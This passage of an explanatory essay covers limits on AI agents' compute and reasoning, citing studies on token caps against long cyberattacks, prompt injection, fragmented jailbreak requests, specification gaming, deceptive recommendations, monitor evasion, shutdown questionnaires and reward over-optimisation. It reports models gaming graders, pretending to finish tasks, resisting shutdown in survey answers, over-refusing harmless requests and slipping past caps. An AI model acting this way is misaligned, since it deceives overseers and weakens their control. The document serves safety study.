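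Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its software and worries that an attacker could trick the agent into breaking into the company's own network. The company takes The Last Ones as its example of what to prevent, with 20 hours of human work and at least 30 million tokens. To leave a margin, it sets the cap at 10 million. Rearranging the power law gives the longest task that would still fit:

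hours = 20 × (cap ÷ 30 million)<sup>1/b</sup>

The answer is about 6.7 hours with b at 1 and about 4.2 hours with b at 0.7. The agent can still fix a bug that would take a programmer an afternoon. It probably can't finish a two-day job, such as moving an old program to a new database, unless a person divides the work into stages.

The cap limits tasks by length, not purpose, so it allows a four-hour break-in as well as a four-hour repair. An agent can even complete part of the 20-hour attack under the cap. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens. If the company lowered the cap to 2.5 million, the longest task the agent could complete would take a person between about 35 minutes and 1.7 hours, and the company would lose most of the work it wanted the agent for.

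The margin may also be smaller than it looks, because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to the tokens an agent will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) covers 500 programming tasks whose difficulty experts had rated by how long a person would need. The correlation between these ratings and the tokens used was 0.32, where 1 would mean that both ranked the tasks in the same order. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11% took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

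The relation between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for agents also varies by field. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on ordinary computer work, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen, and 44% of the tasks that people find easy were hard for the agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, on the mathematical programming puzzles GPT-5.4 could usually solve, its token use grew as human time to the power of only 0.64. Because tokens rose more slowly than human time, a cap would exclude fewer of the hard problems than a proportional rule predicts.

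A company could instead base the cap on how much compute useful work needs. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The cost per success is high at very low budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A cap near the budget with the lowest cost per success prevents little useful work, but it may not be low enough to stop a dangerous task.

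### How a fixed cap wears out

AISI holds the cap at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress, so that its results stay comparable over time. Under that cap, it estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Each of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, whereas the company's formula allows at most 1.7 hours for a cap of that size. AISI's own estimate of a two-hour horizon also looks low beside these results, perhaps because the fitted curve also reflects failures on shorter tasks.

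To hold the horizon steady, a company would have to keep lowering the cap. If twenty times the tokens makes the horizon seven times as long, then halving the horizon means cutting the tokens to about a third. At the February rate, the company would have to do that every 4.7 months, and a cap of 50 million would be down to a little over 3 million after a year. This calculation is rough because it assumes the curve keeps its shape. The useful tasks that fit under the cap would not get longer either, so each upgrade would only let the company do the same work with fewer tokens, not take on more ambitious work.

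None of this happens to a company that keeps the same model, though the agent might still gain from better tools and software around it. The cap suits a particular model, so someone has to set it again when the model changes. The same applies to effort settings. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at "xhigh", the second-highest level.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens on four of six task sets, but not clearly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. More consistently, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't. MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of another's computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to reach the same performance. Performance levelled off at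 some number of tokens in every period MIRI examined, but that number has grown over time.

A cap set in dollars weakens as tokens get cheaper, even if nobody changes it. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a $10 cap allows about 12 million tokens of the first and 840 million of the second. The second run would not be 70 times as dangerous, because DeepSeek's model was much weaker on the cyber test The Last Ones. But a company could still lose most of the cap's protection by switching to a cheaper model.

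A cap on each run also doesn't limit the number of runs. A thousand runs a day at 10 million tokens each use 10 billion tokens a day. The news site CyberScoop reports that cheap models can now outperform expensive ones in security testing when given more time or run repeatedly, an approach that didn't work six months earlier. To limit total use, a company needs a second cap on all runs combined, including any the agent starts itself.

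### What a low-budget test misses

If a model fails a task with a limit of 2 million tokens, safety testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or ran out of tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to change a decision about its release. Models are most likely to run out of tokens on the longest tasks, which are often the ones testers worry about most.

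Low token budgets also hide some of the progress between models. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

A test at 2.5 million tokens is still the right one for an agent that will run under a firm cap of that size, but it reveals little about what a customer without the cap, or a thief who had copied the weights, could do with the model. Testers would like to predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen and colleagues had some success, and could tell successive generations of models apart from twenty runs that stopped at a million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so testers will still have to pay for long runs. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes from repeating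 such runs over many tasks.

### A cap and the four questions

Even if every alarm and reviewer fails, a firm cap limits the worst outcome when the harm takes a lot of work, because it shortens the longest attack that a given model can complete in one run. It does little to prevent a single bad payment by the invoice agent.

A firm cap counts the tokens an agent uses and stops the run at the limit. Effort settings and advisory budgets are weaker because they work only if the model adjusts its own behaviour. They are convenient for controlling costs, but a company shouldn't rely on them to stop a model that has gone wrong.

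Whoever controls the software can raise or remove a compute cap in seconds. An agent that can edit its own settings or start new runs may also be able to get around the cap.

The cap also creates hazards. It can stop an agent halfway through a database change and leave the records worse than before. Less reasoning can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests and how honest it is.

A tight budget may also lead an agent to leave out important work. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget for each exam and a point value shown for each question. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, with almost no regard for the points. Five of them did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. Telling the models to plan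 spread their effort more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points. If an agent works the same way on a real job and its safety checks come last, a tight cap could cut them first. The company can reduce that risk by putting the checks earlier or giving them a separate budget.

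## How shorter reasoning changes a model's behaviour

A model uses its reasoning to work out how to do a task, and it may also use it to work out whether it should do the task. Capping an agent's reasoning can therefore make it both less capable and less careful. Researchers have tested this by letting models reason for longer or shorter and counting how often they refuse harmful requests, fall for tricks, cheat or recommend lying. Less reasoning made models behave worse in some tests and better in others, partly because the tests measure different kinds of mistake.

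### Recognising a harmful request

Most models refuse a harmful request when it is stated plainly, but they are much more likely to carry it out when it is split into pieces. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests into incomplete fragments and scattered them through the text of a book. They then asked an innocent-sounding question that the model could answer only by putting the fragments together. A second model judged each answer safe unless it fully carried out the original request. Across 15 models, with 64,000 tokens of text, 95% of answers were safe when the whole request appeared in one place, but only 42% were safe when it was in fragments.

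Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. At low effort, 72% of its answers were safe when the fragments stood alone, but only 12% were safe when the fragments were spread through 64,000 tokens. Medium effort raised these to 91% and 40%, and high effort to 92% and 63%. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning but raised the share of safe answers by only one percentage point when the fragments stood alone.

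The reasoning of a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, gives some idea of what went wrong. Given 16,000 tokens of text at low effort, the model wrote about 311 characters of reasoning, or a few sentences. In 72.7% of cases, it put the fragments together but didn't recognise the result as harmful. That fell to 21.7% at medium effort and 13.0% at high effort. Fu and colleagues suggest that assembling the request and judging it compete for the same limited reasoning budget, though they warn that reading the reasoning can't prove this. If they are right, a tightly capped model can do something harmful without having enough reasoning left to notice the harm.

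In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Argonne National Laboratory got a similar result with much smaller models. They took two models, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion weights, that let the user set the length of their reasoning, and trained them further to answer safely. They tested the models on 60 requests written to get around a model's refusals, at reasoning lengths from 512 to 3,600 tokens, and a separate model scored each answer as safe or unsafe. The answers became safer as the reasoning got longer.

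Balaji and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Going from 16 bits to 8 lowered the safety score by 3 to 7%. Going to 4 bits cut it from 40% to 10% at a reasoning length of 512 tokens. Because quantisation alters the weights, it is more like substituting a weaker model than limiting how the same model runs, and in this case the weaker model was easier to misuse.

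Researchers have argued that a quantised model can recover the safety it lost through quantisation by reasoning for longer in the same time. In one of their own examples, though, the 8-bit version of the smaller model reasoned for 2,048 tokens in about 19 seconds and scored slightly lower than the original did with 1,024 tokens in about 15 seconds. The test used only 60 requests with one answer to each, so a difference this small means little.

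### Resisting attacks

An agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions that an attacker has planted. Security researchers call this prompt injection. For instance, a forged invoice could include an instruction for the invoice agent to pay a different account.

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. The models had no special training against these attacks. When the models read web pages with planted instructions, extra reasoning reduced the attackers' success rate to zero in most settings.

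Forty people tried by hand to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much computation it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five computation settings and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three middle settings ranged only from 15.6 to 16.8.

Extra reasoning gave little protection against attacks when the rules were unclear. An automated attacker that could rephrase a harmful question usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues think the model's rules probably allowed it to answer many of the rephrased questions, since the same information often has harmless uses.

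In some arithmetic tests, an attacker tried to make the model give seven times the right answer. The attack failed when the model had very little computation, apparently because it couldn't manage the extra step. The attack often succeeded with somewhat more computation and failed again with much more. A severe cap on reasoning may therefore make a model safe by leaving it unable to do what the attacker wants, while a moderate cap may leave it able to comply but not careful enough to refuse.

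Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated this kind of test on 12 smaller open models. They cut off the reasoning at a set budget or, if a model finished early, added the word "Wait" to keep it going. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with a budget of 16,000. It kept a secret in around 60% of attempts at the lower budget and around 80% at the higher one. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models.

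Wu and colleagues object that OpenAI's result assumes attackers can see only the final answer. When they checked the reasoning itself for secrets, planted instructions and unsafe content, robustness fell rather than rose as the reasoning got longer. By that measure, the model R1-Qwen-14B scored about 90% against planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning, but below 20% with 16,000.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each token has at least a small chance *p* of giving something away, then for a chain of *L* tokens

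chance of at least one leak ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>

If each reasoning token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a particular behaviour, that behaviour has about a 1% chance of appearing within 100 tokens and about an 80% chance within 16,000. The real chance surely varies from token to token, but extending a text can't make the behaviour less likely to appear in it, because the longer text still contains everything in the shorter one.

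This measure probably overstates the danger from planted instructions, since a model may mention an instruction in its reasoning and then reject it. But a single mention of a secret is enough for an attacker who can read the reasoning. Although developers often hide the reasoning from users, Wu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal it. Some models also use tools while they reason, so they could do harm before they give a final answer.

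Extra reasoning has other limits. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the benefit fades against attackers who can use the model's internal calculations or who attack through images, although extra computation can sometimes still help against them.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers a model's accuracy. They tested nine models in two setups. In one, they requested different reasoning budgets. In the other, they let the model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the answers that used less reasoning with those that used more.

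At least some models did worse on three types of task when they reasoned for longer. The first was simple counting with distractions. For example, a model might be told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with no reasoning, but as its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distraction was computer code.

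Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The remaining task was a set of logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, in which the longest attempts often went through one needless hypothesis after another.

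On the puzzles, longer answers were less accurate when the models chose their own length, but the results were mixed when the researchers requested a reasoning budget. A model may write at length because it is already struggling with the puzzle, in which case stopping it early wouldn't have helped. The results with requested budgets are therefore better evidence of what a cap would do, and they show less harm from long reasoning.

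Gema and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions about AI safety, including how they would feel about a shutdown. As its reasoning got longer, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted the shutdown less often, falling from 60% to 47%. It often added that its apparent wish to continue might only be simulated. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 stayed at about 71%. These are answers to a questionnaire, not attempts to avoid a shutdown. Most of the other safety questions produced flat or noisy trends.

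### Cheating and honesty

Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way that its designers didn't intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests for it in eight settings. In one, the model has to complete several small jobs, but the file that should describe one of them is empty. Some models make up an answer, because the grading program checks only the format. In another setting, the model can reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

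Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low. For three of them, high effort meant 16,000 tokens and low effort meant 2,480. The difference could be due to chance for half of the models, and every model cheated less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with no reasoning at all. Shortening the reasoning might therefore reduce cheating a little, but switching it off could increase it.

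Training seems to matter more than reasoning effort in how often a model games its tasks, and a cap on reasoning can't undo the effect of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to good results. The second model gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often than the first.

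Cheating may also need very little reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a way to detect it by cutting off a model's reasoning at various points and forcing an answer each time. A model that has found a loophole scores well after only a small part of its reasoning. If loopholes usually take less reasoning than honest solutions, a tight cap on reasoning will rule out honest solutions before it rules out loopholes.

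Models were generally more honest when they reasoned more. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested models on everyday dilemmas in which being honest had a downside. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a colleague produced, and you will lose a raise if you correct the mistake. The model had to recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one. Open models from three families favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. They favoured it more often when asked to deliberate first, and more still when the deliberation was longer, up to 64 sentences. Reasoning also led Gemini 3 Flash to favour honesty more often, but the low, medium and high settings gave nearly the same results.

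The arguments in the reasoning don't seem to explain why models are more honest when they reason for longer. Yuan and colleagues removed the decision from the text and had another model guess it from the rest. The guesses were about 97% accurate when the recommendation was honest but 53% accurate, close to chance, when it was deceptive. The researchers think deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the question or running it again reverses them more often than honest ones, so longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reach the honest answer. The test covers what a model recommends, which may differ from what it would do as an agent.

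### What a monitor can see

If reasoning gives so little warning of a deceptive recommendation, a monitor that reads it will miss some bad behaviour. But in most of the tests in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a monitor did much better with the written reasoning, or "chain of thought", than with the actions and answers alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the details.

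Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models at different effort settings on 13 evaluations, using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. They scored the monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it caught by the share of innocent runs it cleared. Random guessing would score 0.25, and a monitor that caught 80% of bad runs and cleared 95% of innocent ones would score 0.76. Scores tended to rise as the reasoning got longer, and were generally quite low when it was short. The researchers doubt that anyone could rely on monitoring when reasoning is short unless monitors become far more capable.

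Long reasoning may also be harder to disguise. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models from two open families got worse at controlling what appears in their reasoning when OpenAI let them think for longer.

Some lies leave no trace in a model's reasoning, however long the reasoning is. In one group of tests, the model's tools failed or essential information was missing, and the model could misbehave simply by pretending it had finished the job. Monitors missed many of these cases, probably because such a simple lie needs no planning. The monitors and the models they checked were all from OpenAI, which may have made the reasoning unusually easy for the monitors to follow.

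A developer that would otherwise run a large model at low effort could run a smaller one at higher effort. OpenAI found that the smaller model can be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, although it uses more computation in total. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A remedy that takes less computation is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything improper and let the monitor read its reasoning about the reply, which helped most at low effort.

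Limiting the length of reasoning during training could do more lasting damage than capping it in a finished model. Guan and colleagues expect such limits to teach a model to compress its reasoning and leave out whatever it doesn't need for the answer. They saw no serious decline in monitorability across the two large training runs they examined. OpenAI has said it will report monitorability in the system cards (safety documents) of its future reasoning models, which should show whether this changes.

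### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The tests with fragments and planted instructions contained something the model needed to notice, and longer reasoning gave it more chances to do so. In the counting questions, the obvious answer was correct, so longer reasoning mostly made the model more likely to be misled by the distractors.

Reasoning also helps more when the model has a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to prompts that told the models to ignore any other instructions. Training can also supply the rule. Fu and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two versions of it given safety training designed for reasoning models. On the fragmented requests, the share of safe answers rose from 34% in the original to 82% in the first version and 55% in the second. But the first version also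 refused 41% of a set of harmless requests and the second refused 36%, compared with 1.6% for the original.

The effect also depends on who can read the reasoning. A long chain of reasoning helps both the company's monitor and any attacker who can see it. The company therefore has reason to record the reasoning and keep it from outsiders, but not necessarily to shorten it.

Models also differ, as o3 and Sonnet 4 did on the shutdown questions. Switching reasoning off can also have a different effect from shortening it. The Claude models cheated more with no reasoning than with a little, but Gema and colleagues found that several models gave worse answers about corrigibility once reasoning was on, and then changed little as it got longer. Nearly all of these models are older than the ones companies now use, so the figures are a poor guide to how a current model will respond to a cap on reasoning.

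### Whether a reasoning cap is milder

Milder conditions should reduce the harm from an accident without making accidents much more frequent. A reasoning cap can fail to do either, so it isn't milder in general. In the test with 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b fully carried out 88% of the harmful requests at low effort and 37% at high effort. For low effort to cause no more total harm than high effort, each harmful answer would have had to be about 58% less harmful. That seems unlikely, because the judge counted only answers that met the request in full.

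The balance is different for a long network attack, because a cap on the whole run can prevent the model from completing one even if it decides to try. But capping only the reasoning is a poor way to get the same protection. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models on four sets of tasks, agents with reasoning switched off compensated by taking more steps. If those steps include payments or deletions, the agent is acting more often, with less thought before each action.

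The answer to the fourth question, which other hazard the limit raises, depends on the job. The invoice agent reads messages from strangers. Short reasoning would probably make it more likely to obey an instruction in a forged invoice, and would leave a monitor less to read when it did. But short reasoning might also slightly reduce cheating and the chance that a secret appears in the reasoning. For this agent, it would make more sense to set a minimum amount of reasoning than a maximum, and to cap the whole run and keep the bank balance small. A program that answers simple questions, has no tools and shows its reasoning to the public might well be safer with short reasoning.

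A company would need to test its model at the effort setting it intends to use, since a refusal rate measured at high effort may not hold at low effort. Even then, the model may reason less in use than it did in testing. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could add text to a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made other attacks on it more likely to succeed. A company that relies on long reasoning for safety should therefore check how much reasoning the model does in use.

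## Optimising less hard

How intensively an AI system runs can be measured by how much computation it uses, or by how hard it optimises for the highest score on its goal. A company can't write down everything it cares about, so it might score the invoice agent on something it can measure, such as the share of bills paid on time. Researchers call this kind of stand-in a proxy. A good clerk would score well on it, but the highest possible score might come from paying every invoice the moment it arrives, including forged ones.

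This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Random error in the proxy does the least damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the case where the score is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the two vary equally, an action that scores 4 points above average has an expected true value only 2 points above average. Higher-scoring actions are still better on average. True value falls only if the proxy is wrong in some more systematic way among the highest scores.

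*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages happen because the system shuts equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do much damage, but a very capable one could loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the code still passed, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

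*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that noise causes trouble even under weak optimisation, but that the worst failures, in which something actively exploits the proxy, tend to appear only under strong optimisation. A proxy that works well in mild tests may therefore fail under stronger optimisation.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent that deliberately stops short of the highest score. Taylor called it a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarised. It chooses an action in four steps:

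1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. For the invoice agent, this might be how often a competent clerk would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by their estimated value.
3. Go down the ranking until the actions so far make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of those actions at random, in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

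With *q* at 1, the agent imitates the clerk. As *q* approaches 0, it picks the highest-ranked action the clerk would ever take.

The limit on harm follows from the last step. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action outside the top fraction has no chance of selection, and one inside it has its base probability divided by *q*. So Q(a) is never more than D(a) ÷ *q*. If c(a) is the harm the action does, and harm is never negative, then

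expected harm = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 ÷ *q*) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantilizer causes at most 1/*q* times as much. The proof doesn't use the ranking, so the limit holds even if the value estimates are so bad that they rank the most harmful action first.

Suppose one in a million of a clerk's decisions is a disaster that costs $10 million, and the rest do no harm. The clerk then causes an expected $10 of harm per decision. The table shows the worst case, in which the disastrous action ranks first. It gives the average score in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

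| Agent | Chance of disaster per decision | Expected harm per decision | Average score above the clerk's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (*q* = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | 0 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 1.75 |
| *q* = 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | 3.37 |
| Maximiser | certain | $10 million | highest available |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.001 roughly doubles the gain in score but multiplies the possible harm by 100. Most companies would probably do better with the larger *q*, especially since the score is only a proxy for what they want. When *q* is one in a million, the guarantee offers almost no protection.

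### What the guarantee needs

The base distribution has to be safe already. *Embedded Agency* compares it to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be fine. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If a clerk does something seriously harmful in one decision out of 50, a quantilizer based on the clerk's decisions, with *q* at 0.1, might do it in one out of five.

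The limit on harm also holds across many decisions only if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each decision. In that case, a thousand payments at *q* = 0.1 cause at most ten times the harm of a thousand payments by the clerk. But if a fraud requires six particular choices in a row, each of which the clerk would make one time in ten, the clerk would complete it by chance once in a million. An agent with *q* at 0.1 could make each of those choices with certainty, and so commit the fraud every time. The agent could avoid this by ranking whole six-step plans and sampling once from the top tenth, which would make the fraud at most ten times as likely as it is with the clerk. For an agent that takes thousands of steps, though, good complete plans may be very hard to find by sampling.

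MIRI mentions another case where quantilizers work poorly, in which ordinary actions tend to do either a great deal of good or a great deal of harm. The base distribution may be acceptable only because the good balances the harm, and a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the good.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, shows that the guarantee on overall performance depends on how the proxy is wrong. The guarantee is useful if there is a limit to how far the proxy can underestimate an action's value. If the proxy can miss any amount of benefit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. For instance, a clerk might phone suppliers before paying them, which prevents fraud but earns no points. A quantilizer that favoured faster payments could lose most of that protection.

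Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score rewarded leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human attempts, did better at the intended task than the maximisers in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation of people only in the hopping game, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two.

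There is still no standard way to train a quantilizer, and an author at the research group Forethought describes this as an open problem. A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing, for example, 1,000 actions from a model, ranking them and picking one of the top 100 at random. This takes a lot of computation when *q* is very small.

### Best-of-*n* sampling

Developers of language models already use something close to a quantilizer. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* responses to the same prompt, a separate program scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The scoring program is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. Its score is therefore a proxy for people's preferences, and a larger *n* makes the system optimise harder for that score.

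Researchers measure the strength of the selection by how far it moves the responses away from the base model's. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. To calculate it, give every response a rank *u* between 0 and 1, so that one response from the base model is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of *n* has rank *u* with density *n* × *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, because the other *n* − 1 must all rank lower. Averaging the natural logarithm of that density gives

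KL divergence = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The result is about 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so the divergence grows slowly with the number of samples.

A limit like Taylor's also applies to best-of-*n*. Best-of-*n* can choose a harmful response only if it is among the *n* samples, which is at most *n* times as likely as getting it in a single draw. The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times the base model's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

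### The peak in true quality

The classic measurements of over-optimisation come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (its weights) stand in for people. They called its score the gold score. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences, and picked responses by the proxy's score. As *n* rose, the gold score first went up and then came down. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was

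gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a test up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave better gold scores, as did more training data, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped.

By this formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's divergence. If the peak comes at 100 samples, all the gain would be lost at about 5 million. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, also led to a peak and a decline, but it moved the model much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* did for the same change in score. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

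In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues compare the decline to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more responses the system compares, the more likely it is to pick one whose proxy score is too high. They call the point where true quality begins to fall the hacking threshold, and their method, HedgeTune, estimates it from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

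One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that was wrong only for the top 5%. It compared always taking the top response with a softer rule, which picks among the *n* responses at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. With about 50 or more samples, the softer rule, when carefully tuned, gave a true score about 10% higher. In tests with trained proxies, where 25% of the training labels were wrong in some runs, the true score again peaked and then fell as *n* grew in some cases. When a proxy was always at odds with true quality, it was best not to select at all.

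Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as *n* grows. The theorem as stated seems too strong. If true quality is *u* − *u*<sup>10</sup> + *u*<sup>100</sup>, where *u* is again the proxy's rank, best-of-*n* improves up to about 4 samples, gets worse until about 25 and then improves again. The theorem does hold when true quality rises and then falls along the proxy's ranking, which is the usual worry. Still, someone tuning *n* should check the whole range rather than stop at the first peak.

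### How far it is worth pushing

More recent work tries to predict where the peak lies. In Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the answer depends on how many human comparisons went into the proxy. If true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the base model can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. More data helps slowly. Even if every comparison is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the logarithmic limit by only about 37%.

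Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. As predicted, the best true score rose with the square root of log M, and the fit was close. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

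The proxy score alone cannot show when the peak has passed. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 512 responses from each of three models to 1,319 problems. As *n* increased, the average proxy score of the chosen response kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They propose a cautious rule for choosing *n* from past data that requires the true result of only one response per prompt. The rule picks the *n* with the largest improvement over the base model after allowing for statistical error, or a single response if no improvement is clear.

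Others change the selection rule itself. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the strength of selection for each prompt, because they find that cautious methods often miss good responses while best-of-*n* exploits the proxy's errors. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge responses by how often they win pairwise comparisons, and describe a variant of best-of-*n* that provably eliminates reward hacking by that measure.

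Nearly all these experiments measure the average quality of short answers, so they show that over-optimisation makes answers worse, not that it causes disasters. Marklund and colleagues study disasters theoretically, using an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They prove that the proxy is safe only if it contains at least a certain amount of information about what people want. That amount grows as any given outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designers then have to specify many safe alternatives. For a coding agent, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

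Their "Goldilocks' law" is more encouraging. However little information people provide, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, beats the best the agent could do with no information. The proof gives no method for finding the proxy or the right amount of optimisation. The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. The assumption is probably too pessimistic in both versions, since people's preferences follow patterns that a model can learn. But the result does identify a fixed goal and a very capable optimiser as the dangerous combination.

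### Stronger optimisers and impatient users

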